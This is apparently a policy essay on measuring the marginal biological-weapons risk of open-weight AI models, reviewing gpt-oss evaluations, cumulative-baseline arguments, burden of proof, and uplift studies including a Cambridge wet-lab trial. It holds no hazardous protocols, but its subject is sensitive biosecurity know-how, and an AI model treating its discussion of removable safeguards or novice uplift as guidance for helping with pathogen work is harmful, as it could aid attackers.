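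The comparison with open models was less reassuring, because the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology. It scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1-0528 on the SecureBio tests. But its lead was mostly small, and on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier, and described the marginal risk over existing open models as "minimal".

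For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, as an upper bound on what attackers could extract from the real one. This set the closed baseline as high as possible, which makes gpt-oss look less risky. But OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so it probably understated what attackers could already do with them and overstated what gpt-oss added. Wallace and colleagues call their estimates noisy and note that most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for key steps.

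OpenAI also had an argument for release that did not depend on comparing gpt-oss with rival models. It had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The modified gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, so OpenAI could argue that the model was also below that level and would be acceptable to release even if there were no rival models.

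Özcan and colleagues criticise the comparison as "based on a moving target". Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Those models then became part of the baseline for later releases.

### Ten small increases

The main objection to marginal risk as a test for releases is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose a regulator blocks any model that adds more than 10% to the existing risk, and developers publish ten models in a row, each adding 5% to the risk left by the last. Every model passes, but together they raise the risk by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If the chance of an attack began at 2% a year, it is now almost 3.3%. Another five such releases would take it past 4%.

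The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk lead people to release an unacceptably dangerous technology without noticing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* rejects comparing a model with its developer's previous open release, which it treats as a slippery slope. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also warn that a series of open releases could raise capabilities to high or critical levels without any single release making a clear jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

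The example assumes that every release adds something, but many open models only match what is already available and add close to nothing. Occasionally one makes a large jump, which a 10% test would catch. The total might therefore rise more slowly than the arithmetic suggests. However, testers are most likely to miss small increases. Some of OpenAI's results had margins of error several percentage points wide, so a developer could honestly report no detectable increase ten times in a row while the total kept rising.

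Competition makes this worse, because each developer can point to the others' models. The argument has been used for closed models as well as open ones. In June 2026, Anthropic defended its closed models by appealing to what was already widely available.

A regulator could stop the baseline from rising with each release by fixing it at a date. If it compares every model with the risk before the first release, a first model that adds 5% passes, but a second that adds another 5% fails, because together they add 10.25%. The regulator would therefore refuse the second developer for adding the same percentage as the first. A developer outside the regulator's reach could also use up the whole allowance by publishing its model's weights. Everyone else would then have to hold back their models, although the risk from the published weights would remain.

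A fixed baseline also gets harder to measure over time. Email filters improve, companies patch their software, and people who have used AI for years no longer work as they did before it. A regulator in 2030 could only guess what the risk would be with 2024 models and 2030 defences.

Alternatively, the regulator can set a ceiling on cumulative risk. Developers wouldn't need to agree on a starting date, but someone would have to estimate the total risk, which is much harder than comparing two models on the same test. Once published models have pushed the risk above the ceiling, enforcing it would achieve much less, because blocking the next release prevents only the risk that release would add.

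Marginal risk seems to be the right measure of what blocking one release would achieve today, but a regulator writing a rule for a series of releases seems to need the cumulative figure. The regulator also needs to set its limit on cumulative risk before open models reach it.

### The right quantity and the burden of proof

Advocates of waiting often claim both that marginal risk is the right quantity to look at and that someone must prove it is positive before the government acts. People can accept the first claim and reject the second.

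Many people, including some who worry a great deal about misuse, accept that a model's harm should be compared with what already exists. In their comments to NTIA, Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all recommended looking at marginal risk. NTIA cited the Center's concerns about biological models among the arguments for restricting weights. Critics of the shifting baseline also want to take account of what already exists, but they mostly want a better comparison.

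The Business Software Alliance made the second claim in its comment, which said that policy options for open models should be considered only as their marginal risk becomes better understood. Casado makes the same claim in his case for waiting. Kapoor and colleagues come close to it, suggesting that policymakers consider further interventions if the marginal risk proves large enough to worry about once researchers have reduced the uncertainty.

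But even if marginal risk is the right quantity to consider, officials have to decide what to do before anyone knows its value. They can use an estimate, without proof that the marginal risk is positive. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that they see an 80% chance that a model adds no risk and a 20% chance that it adds one percentage point to the yearly probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the model is $2 billion a year. A restriction that prevented this loss for $500 million a year would be worth having, even though the model probably adds no risk and no study has shown otherwise. A restriction that cost $5 billion a year would not be.

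The developer can also bear the burden of proof, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and a regulator could require the same of every developer. Anyone who thinks the government should bear it instead needs a further reason, such as the drawbacks of restrictions or the expectation that smaller incidents will give warning of larger ones.

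## The claim that models add nothing to what is already online

The third premise in the case for waiting is that models add little risk. The simplest version is that they only repeat what anyone can find online. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) quotes this conclusion in support of its sceptical review.

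The commission may have been right about the models of the time, but it overlooked that a model can add risk without providing new information, by making existing information much easier to use.

### Four things the claim can mean

Someone who says that a model adds nothing to the internet could mean any of the following:

1. The facts are public.
2. A novice could find and assemble them just as quickly with a search engine.
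3. The model can't answer any question that a search can't.
4. Information isn't what holds attackers back.

Suppose someone's boiler won't light, and the manufacturer has put the manual online. An owner who has never opened the manual might still need a day to find the right page and understand it. A heating engineer on the phone could ask what the owner sees and notice that he has misread a gauge, which the owner couldn't learn from a search. If the owner already has the tools and the spare part, advice is the only thing he lacks. The facts are public in this example, but the other three claims are false.

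Each claim needs different evidence. Researchers can check whether the facts are public by comparing a model's answers with the published literature. They need an uplift study, comparing people who use the model with people who use only the internet, to find out whether people could have done as well by searching. Neither method shows whether lack of information was the main obstacle, because that depends on what happens when people try to do the physical work.

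### The first planning studies

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the best-known early test, a role-playing exercise at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Teams of three posed as attackers and had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. In the main comparison, four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

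The teams with models averaged 3.30 and the teams without them averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, which means a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time if the models made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to give an attacker a sound basis for acting.

Walsh (2024), discussing the limitations of such studies, writes that RAND's researchers concluded that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. The study's twelve teams are too few to support that conclusion. The published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the models could plausibly have changed plan scores by between -1.2 and +0.8 points. An increase of 0.8 points would be substantial, since the average plan scored about 3.4.

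The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than the models. Two extra teams, which had a model but little experience of biology or language models, produced the worst and third-worst plans of the 15. Another extra team, made up of people highly experienced with language models, produced the best. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success on the biological side to diligent reading of academic papers. (Its score is not quite comparable, because fewer judges assessed the plan and they skipped the group discussion that lowered the other teams' scores.)

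One of the two models refused to answer so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The exercise therefore partly measured the models' safeguards, which users can remove from an open-weight model.

The participants' comments help separate the claim's meanings. One team said that its model "just saves time" and "doesn't seem to have anything that's not in the literature". If that team was right, the facts were public but took longer to find without the model. Other teams disagreed that it saved time, and one thought that checking the model's answers might have slowed the team down. Mouton and colleagues found that the worrying answers mostly matched information readily available online, and took this as a sign that models don't substantially increase the risk. That inference has the same gap as the commission's.

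A larger OpenAI study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), compared people using the internet alone with people using the internet and GPT-4. The participants were 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. The study found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. On a ten-point scale, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The larger gain for experts is therefore at most a hint that people need some knowledge to use a model well.

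OpenAI also said that information about biological hazards is "relatively easy" to find online without AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons*. Models could still provide real uplift, because people who can easily find a fact may make more mistakes when they use it without help.

Peppin and colleagues reviewed these two studies and two others in December 2024. In the third study, small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might cause a pandemic, but the study did not compare chatbots with the internet. In the fourth, Anthropic tested Claude 3 and found "minor uplift" but did not fully report its methods or statistical significance. The reviewers concluded that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet.

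The review's conclusion was a reasonable reading of weak evidence, but slightly overstated. The review said that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, but its own table lists the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear, and RAND's average had gone down. It also warned that its findings offered no conclusions about future models and that dismissing the risk would be irresponsible. Anyone who cites the review as evidence about the models of 2026 is ignoring both warnings.

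### Questions that a search rarely answers

After these studies, researchers built harder tests of practical knowledge. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, made by the non-profits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, but leaves out explicitly hazardous material, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains. Respondents must usually pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Someone guessing at a list of five would be right about 3% of the time.

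*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) reports that experts scored 22.2% on the test. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The paper also reports that when the test appeared in 2025, the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities.

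This is strong evidence against the claim that a model can answer only what a search can. The experts could search, and they knew far better than a novice what to search for, but they still got most of the questions wrong. The relevant facts may well all have been online, but facts that a virologist can't find and apply in half an hour aren't available in the way the commission's conclusion suggests.

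Open models can do this too. Code World Model, an open-weight model Meta built for programming, scored roughly as well as human experts on this test and a similar one about human pathogens, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). It did no better than other open models.

Models' results depend on the type of question, however. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. Another 108 questions asked for a written explanation of how to fix a serious error that someone had introduced into a common laboratory procedure. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience attempted these, and every model scored below both the median scientist (42%) and the scientists' consensus answers (54%). Those models date from August 2025 or earlier, so the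 result may no longer hold, but it shows that a high score on one test of practical biology doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

### What novices gained

A model's own score doesn't show how much it helps a person. Zhang and colleagues tested how much models helped 57 novices, who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, mostly with backgrounds in the arts and social sciences, answered written questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and worked on longer coding exercises, with or without models. Participants with models could use several at once, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Those working without models had to avoid even the AI summaries in search results.

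Novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The average scores below include the one exception:

| Task | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| A coding task in biology | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| A long virology exercise | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

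The study's headline figure is easy to misread as a ratio of accuracies. The abstract states that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the results section describes the interval as one for an odds ratio. An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report, while multiplying the accuracy itself by 4.16 would give almost 21%. Models therefore raised accuracy by a factor of about three and a half.

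This is the clearest evidence against the claim that a novice could do as well by searching. The searchers' scores stayed largely flat as they worked longer, while the scores of people with models rose on most of the tests.

The long virology exercise offers a possible explanation for some of the models' advantage. Both groups received the key scientific paper before they started, and the models gave no significant benefit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper meant participants only had to read the right literature, not find it. If so, a model helps most when a novice doesn't know what to look for. This would be consistent with the claim that the facts are public, and would also explain why novices can find them hard to use.

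Models also seem to help people catch their mistakes. Participants with models were more likely to describe fixing a serious error in their work, by an estimated 37 percentage points. The estimate is rough, because a language model classified the participants' notes and the confidence interval runs from about 6 to 67 points. But an ordinary search engine doesn't check drafts for errors.

The study has important weaknesses. The written tests, including both capabilities tests, depended on just ten people. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. The comparison with experts also favours the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question on these tests while the experts had at most 30. Novices with models still scored below the experts on a test of molecular biology, at 25.3% compared with 32.5%.

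The study could understate what models add in other ways. The best model working alone scored 49.2% on that molecular biology test, nearly twice the score of the novices with access to models, so people who learn to use models better could gain more. The study also used models from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. This figure comes from participants' notes, and failing to mention a problem is weaker evidence than reporting that there was none. The virology test also gave models little reason to refuse, because it leaves out the most hazardous material. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how the same models would have responded to an explicit request for help with a weapon.

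### Trials run by developers

Developers also test their models on people, often with tasks closer to planning an attack. Zhang and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 notably helped novices plan how to acquire bioweapons. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also criticise earlier studies of such help for being extremely small, with as few as eight to ten participants.

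Anthropic has also run trials with experts since at least 2025. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned how to cause a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model did significantly better than those with only the internet, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Trained biologists know how to search the literature, so their gain is hard to explain by saying that the model only makes searching easier for beginners.

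These trials deserve somewhat less weight than independent ones. Anthropic designs them, runs them and decides how much to publish, and it keeps many details confidential for safety reasons. It also has an interest in either result, since an alarming one makes the model look impressive and supports Anthropic's case for compulsory testing, while a reassuring one makes the model easier to release.

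### Better answers are not weapons

Sceptics can accept these results and still reply that an attacker with correct answers would have to obtain materials and equipment, do difficult laboratory work and release the weapon effectively. Peppin and colleagues argue that language models may not help with any of this, and they cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access. They also quote OpenAI's 2024 assessment that its o1 model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that non-experts would still lack hands-on skills "that the models cannot replace".

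The historical record partly supports this reply. Mouton and colleagues found only 36 attacks with biological weapons among the 209,706 terrorist attacks in a database covering 50 years, or about 0.017% (they mistakenly give 0.0001%). The median attack killed nobody. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compares AI with genetic engineering and gene synthesis, which also had both good and harmful uses, and calls the worst-case scenarios unlikely with AI as it stood at the time.

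But the estimate of 30,000 people partly weakens the sceptics' case. If attacks are rare because few people have the expertise, a model that supplies some of it could enlarge the group. The increase would depend on how much of the expertise is tacit. Troubleshooting a failed experiment was once a standard example of what scientists learn only at the bench, and models now answer written questions about it better than most virologists. This suggests that less of the expertise is tacit than people assumed, though it doesn't show that a novice can follow the advice with real cells and instruments.

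According to Mouton and colleagues, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed in its attack with botulinum toxin because it understood the bacterium poorly. The example counts against the view that a lack of knowledge has never held attackers back, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot would have helped, since the cult may have lacked practical skill more than facts.

RAND has published a much more alarming assessment since its 2024 exercise. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue from examples that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Such examples are evidence of what a model can explain, but they don't show whether users could have carried out the instructions. They also lack a comparison group, so they don't show how well the same users would have managed without the model.

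A model can also raise the risk of an attack even if it helps only with planning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a would-be attacker has a 10% chance of producing a sound plan and a 1% chance of then carrying it out. The overall chance of success is 0.1%. A model that raises the first figure to 30% and gives no help in the laboratory triples the overall chance to 0.3%, even though the laboratory is still by far the bigger obstacle. To conclude that the model adds nothing, a sceptic would have to argue that the chance of carrying out the plan is practically zero. Peppin and colleagues don't go that far, and in their own table they rate the barrier to making some kinds of pathogen as only medium.

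The facts are therefore public, at least for most of what researchers have tested, but a regulator can infer little about risk from that. It is no longer true that a search would serve a novice as well as a model would, or that it could answer everything a model can. The sceptics' best remaining claim is that information alone isn't enough to make a weapon, which hardly anyone disputes. That leaves open how much a model helps with the physical work, which tests done at a computer can't measure.

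## Laboratory trials that found no significant effect

Researchers have to put people in a laboratory to find out whether models help with physical work, and few have done so. Most public attempts were brief or had ten participants or fewer. The exception is a trial that Active Site, a research non-profit, ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported that novices with AI models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet.

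This careful study surprised many experts, and it is the best evidence for the premise that models add little risk. But it supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it.

### Eight weeks at the bench

Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. All of them received four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

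The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial is better evidence about open-weight models than a test of the public chatbots would have been.

Participants worked alone for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Asking them to make a dangerous virus would have been unethical, so they attempted five stand-in tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that can't copy itself. The other two were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

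Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began. The staff who scored the samples did not know which group each one came from.

### What happened

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

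| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Five coin tosses produce at least four heads almost a fifth of the time, so the pattern alone is weak evidence.

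Growing cells came closest to a significant effect, with a p-value of 0.059, and people with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was significant (80% compared with 63%). That result calls for some caution because it is one of many comparisons and excludes people who dropped out after random assignment.

Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and a larger share of the group with AI models completed each step in 21 of the 22 cases. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who gets far in a task has also passed its earlier steps. Still, they used a statistical model of this progress to estimate the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

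Finally, the researchers pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. Given the assumptions of their analysis, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and about an 86% probability that models help at all. They had not planned this analysis before seeing the results, so it should count for less than the main one.

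### What the null result excludes

A null result means that the data are compatible with no effect, and the confidence interval shows what other effects they are compatible with. In the main comparison, people with models were 0.79 times as likely to finish as people without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Models might therefore have cut a novice's chance of finishing by about three quarters, or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

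(The upper limit of 2.62 matches the one in the pooled estimate by coincidence. The main interval is for finishing the whole core sequence and rests on nine completions. The pooled interval is for a single typical task and draws on all five.)

The trial does rule out a gain as large as experts expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts and virologists, to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. At 27%, about 21 people with models would have finished, but only four did. The data also exclude a gain of more than about 7 percentage points, while the forecasters expected 15.

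But the forecasters' increase from 12% to 27% multiplies the chance of success by 2.25, and that ratio is still inside the interval. The ratio is probably more useful than the percentage-point increase for judging real attackers, whose starting chance of success may be very different from that of students in a fully equipped laboratory.

The interval is so wide because very few participants completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group to complete them, but only 6.6% did. They calculate that, at this rate, a trial of this size had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate to about 12%.

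A regulator who wants a null result to be reassuring should decide beforehand how large an effect is tolerable, then check whether the whole interval falls below it. The Cambridge trial rules out a tripling of novices' success rate, but not a doubling. A trial would need about 900 people, six times as many as the Cambridge trial, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, assuming that models make no difference and 6.6% of novices finish.

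The two standards therefore lead to different decisions from the same data. This trial wouldn't justify restricting a model if the government must first show measured uplift, but it also wouldn't justify releasing one if the developer must first rule out a doubling.

How much uplift is tolerable depends on the harm. Suppose a group of attackers has a 1% chance of success each year and the pooled ratio applies to them. Models would raise that chance to 1.4% on the central estimate and 2.6% at the upper limit. If a successful attack kills ten people, the central estimate adds one expected death every 25 years, which most people would consider too little to justify a burdensome restriction. If it kills a million, the central estimate adds 4,000 expected deaths a year and the upper limit adds 16,000. The example is rough, because the ratio describes one laboratory task and an attack involves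 many steps, some of them outside the laboratory. But it shows why a finding of "no significant effect" isn't enough to establish that the uplift is tolerable when the harm would be catastrophic.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. The work took three days, and anyone who failed could try once more.

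On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it finished. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical check then confirmed the protein in three samples from the group with the model and two from the group without it.

These results point in the same direction as most of the Cambridge results, but they are nearly worthless as a measurement. Only four people succeeded on the first attempt, and chance alone would put at least three of them in the group with the model about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

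Romero-Severson and colleagues think significance tests are poorly suited to this kind of study, because people vary too much and success is hard to measure. They would rather record where people go wrong and how the model contributes. In an early version of the study with voice and video, ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. Observations like this are a good way to learn how models help or mislead people, but they are hard to use under a rule that requires measured uplift.

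Task difficulty was also a problem in both trials. Most of the Los Alamos control group eventually finished, which left the model little room to help, while almost nobody in Cambridge completed the core tasks. Active Site notes that it could detect differences more easily on tasks where about half the participants succeeded. Researchers could probably learn more from a future trial by choosing moderately difficult tasks or allowing more time.

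### Was hands-on skill the barrier?

Sceptics think the Cambridge result confirms that a lack of tacit knowledge holds novices back. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill comes from hands-on mentorship and includes muscle memory that nobody acquires by reading. The virologist Michael Imperiale, quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, says that making a virus is harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping it works.

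Some of the trial's details fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as more helpful than any single model. Between weeks two and eight, people with models lost confidence in them, while people without models became more confident that one would have helped.

Other details fit this explanation badly. Experts had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because it depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher, and it was also the task on which models seemed to help most. People with models did slightly worse on only one task, assembling DNA, which begins with a problem they could solve at a computer.

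In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, examined that task more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people with models as requesting the correct pieces, but only 12 of them succeeded, so poor hands-on skill seemed to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many people had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%, about twice what the original count suggested.

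The models caused at least some of the wrong choices. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, told Hindustan Times that they often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 avoid several serious errors that the trial's models made, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse.

The reanalysis can't show how the 27 people who used the wrong pieces would have done with the right ones. The 29 who used the right pieces may also have already been better at laboratory work. But the reanalysis considerably weakens the sceptics' explanation, because developers can fix wrong advice much more easily than they can give someone practical skill. If wrong advice caused much of the failure, the null result is weaker evidence about later models.

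Most forecasters lowered their estimates of the danger only slightly, if at all, after seeing the result. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters, before and after, how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that led to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. This response seems about right for one informative but imprecise study.

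### Who the trial leaves out

Attackers with some biological training may be a greater concern than novices. A senior American biodefence researcher, for example, was probably responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters. Someone with training already has part of the skill, knows what to ask, and is more likely to notice when a model is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a bad answer, which could explain why models do so well on tests written by experts but helped so little in the laboratory.

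There are vastly more novices than biologists, so a small gain for each novice could still matter. That's a reason to study both groups, but so far researchers have studied only novices in the laboratory. Anthropic has tested how well biologists plan an attack with its models, but no published trial seems to have measured whether models help trained people do the physical work.

In an article for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Cambridge trial, explains why trials with experts are harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. Researchers could partly reduce this problem by having each expert do one task with a model and a similar one without it, then comparing the results.

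The trial also left out much of what a real novice would face. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. But participants could not ask anyone for help, online or in person, and had only eight weeks. Many never learned to use the models well, and 40% of those who had them never uploaded a picture, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a failing experiment. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

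### Results that go out of date

The newest model in the trial was already six months old when the results appeared in February 2026, and participants could use it only during the last few days of the trial. Developers have since released much more capable models.

No laboratory trial of people using 2026 models seems to have been published, and the recent evidence comes mainly from tests of the models alone. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. A model that reads a messy result correctly is probably more useful to a novice, but the Cambridge trial is a reason not to infer how much people gain from a model's score.

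A repeat trial might also find little effect. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster predicted that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial, rising to 11% in 2030. If 25% finished with models and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the yearly risk of a large outbreak would rise to 0.7%. These forecasts deserve only moderate weight, because the same people had badly overestimated the effect in the first trial and had not seen the reanalysis of the models' mistakes.

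Running trials more often would help. Righetti reports that this trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that four new frontier models came out during it. He considers a trial for every release infeasible and proposes one about every six months, with quicker tests of each model in between. He thinks a shortage of skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money, and that later trials can be faster now that researchers know how to run them.

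His proposal only works if developers can undo a release. If a trial shows that a closed model is more dangerous than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards, and a few months of extra risk may be tolerable. METR's article acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases nobody can roll back, including open weights.

NTIA's advice to test closed models first would leave little time for a trial like this one. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, and the Cambridge trial took almost eight months from its first session to publication. Even if researchers began a trial of that length the day a closed model came out, anyone could probably download an equally capable model before they published the results.

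## Kinds of evidence that a model could be misused, and what each shows

Regulators often can't wait for a laboratory trial, so they have to judge a model on the other evidence they have. The table orders seven kinds of evidence by how close they are to real harm, from an argument that someone could misuse a model to a case with a victim.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | What one must still infer | Typical error |
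|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility argument | Nothing known rules the misuse out | That the model can do it and that someone would try | A good story hides a weak step |
| Knowledge benchmark (a set of test questions) | The model can answer relevant questions | That people could act on the answers and lacked them before | Treating an exam score as practical ability |
| Expert red-teaming (specialists try to get dangerous help) | The model can help someone who is good at asking | That less skilled people would get the same help, and only from the model | Having no comparison group |
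| Controlled uplift study | The model helped these people with this task | That real attackers and real tasks are similar | Using too few people, then reading a null result as no effect |
| End-to-end demonstration in a realistic simulation | The model can carry out a whole attack under test conditions | That it would work on real targets and that attackers would use it | Forgetting what the simulation leaves out |
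| Observed attempt | Someone tried, and used a model | That the model improved their chances | Counting use as help |
| Attributed harm | Someone suffered, and investigators think the model contributed | That the harm would not have happened anyway | Blaming the model for the attacker's own skill |

People often skip the inferences in the third column. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing what someone claims about a model with what they tested. Its main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but not the claim some developers have made that the model reasons like a graduate scientist.

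The same is true of tests of dangerous knowledge. The Cambridge laboratory trial is a good reason not to assume that a model that scores well on written virology questions would help a novice do laboratory work.

### Closeness to harm and strength of evidence

Evidence from a real attack may be no stronger than evidence from a test. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot throughout a successful ransomware attack on a hospital. The harm is real, but nobody knows how the gang would have done without the chatbot. If 60% of criminal hackers use chatbots for everything they do, about 60% of successful attacks will involve one even if chatbots are useless. Comparing gangs that use chatbots with gangs that don't would help, but it could still mislead if the more skilled gangs adopted chatbots first.

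A randomized trial solves this problem by randomly assigning access to the model. The two groups should then be alike on average in everything else, so a large enough difference in their results can be attributed to the model. But the participants may be students attempting a harmless stand-in task in a well-equipped laboratory, so the researchers have to argue that the result carries over to real attackers. The hospital attack needs no such argument because it involved a real attacker.

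A trial and a real-world incident can make a much stronger case together than either does alone, because the trial is better evidence of what caused the result and the incident is better evidence of what happens in the world. Suppose a trial found that a model halved the time people needed to break into a practice network, and police then found gangs using that model to break into real ones. The trial would be evidence that the model speeds up break-ins, and the police finding would be evidence that criminals use it for them.

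### The comparison with medicine

Doctors usually rank medical evidence by how well a study isolates cause and effect. Reviews of several randomized trials come first, followed by single trials, observational studies and case reports, with expert opinion near the bottom. A report of harm attributed to AI is essentially a case report, so it would rank well below an uplift trial.

The medical ranking has exceptions. GRADE, a widely used system for rating medical evidence, lowers the rating of a trial if its patients or outcomes differ from the ones doctors care about. By that rule, every biological uplift trial on a stand-in task would get a lower rating. Case reports can be enough evidence when an effect is dramatic. In 1961, doctors linked the sedative thalidomide to birth defects largely through case reports, because the defects were otherwise so rare that coincidence was a poor explanation.

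But the comparison fails in several ways. Medical researchers can measure the outcome they care about, such as whether patients survive, while no ethical trial can measure whether participants manage to build a weapon.

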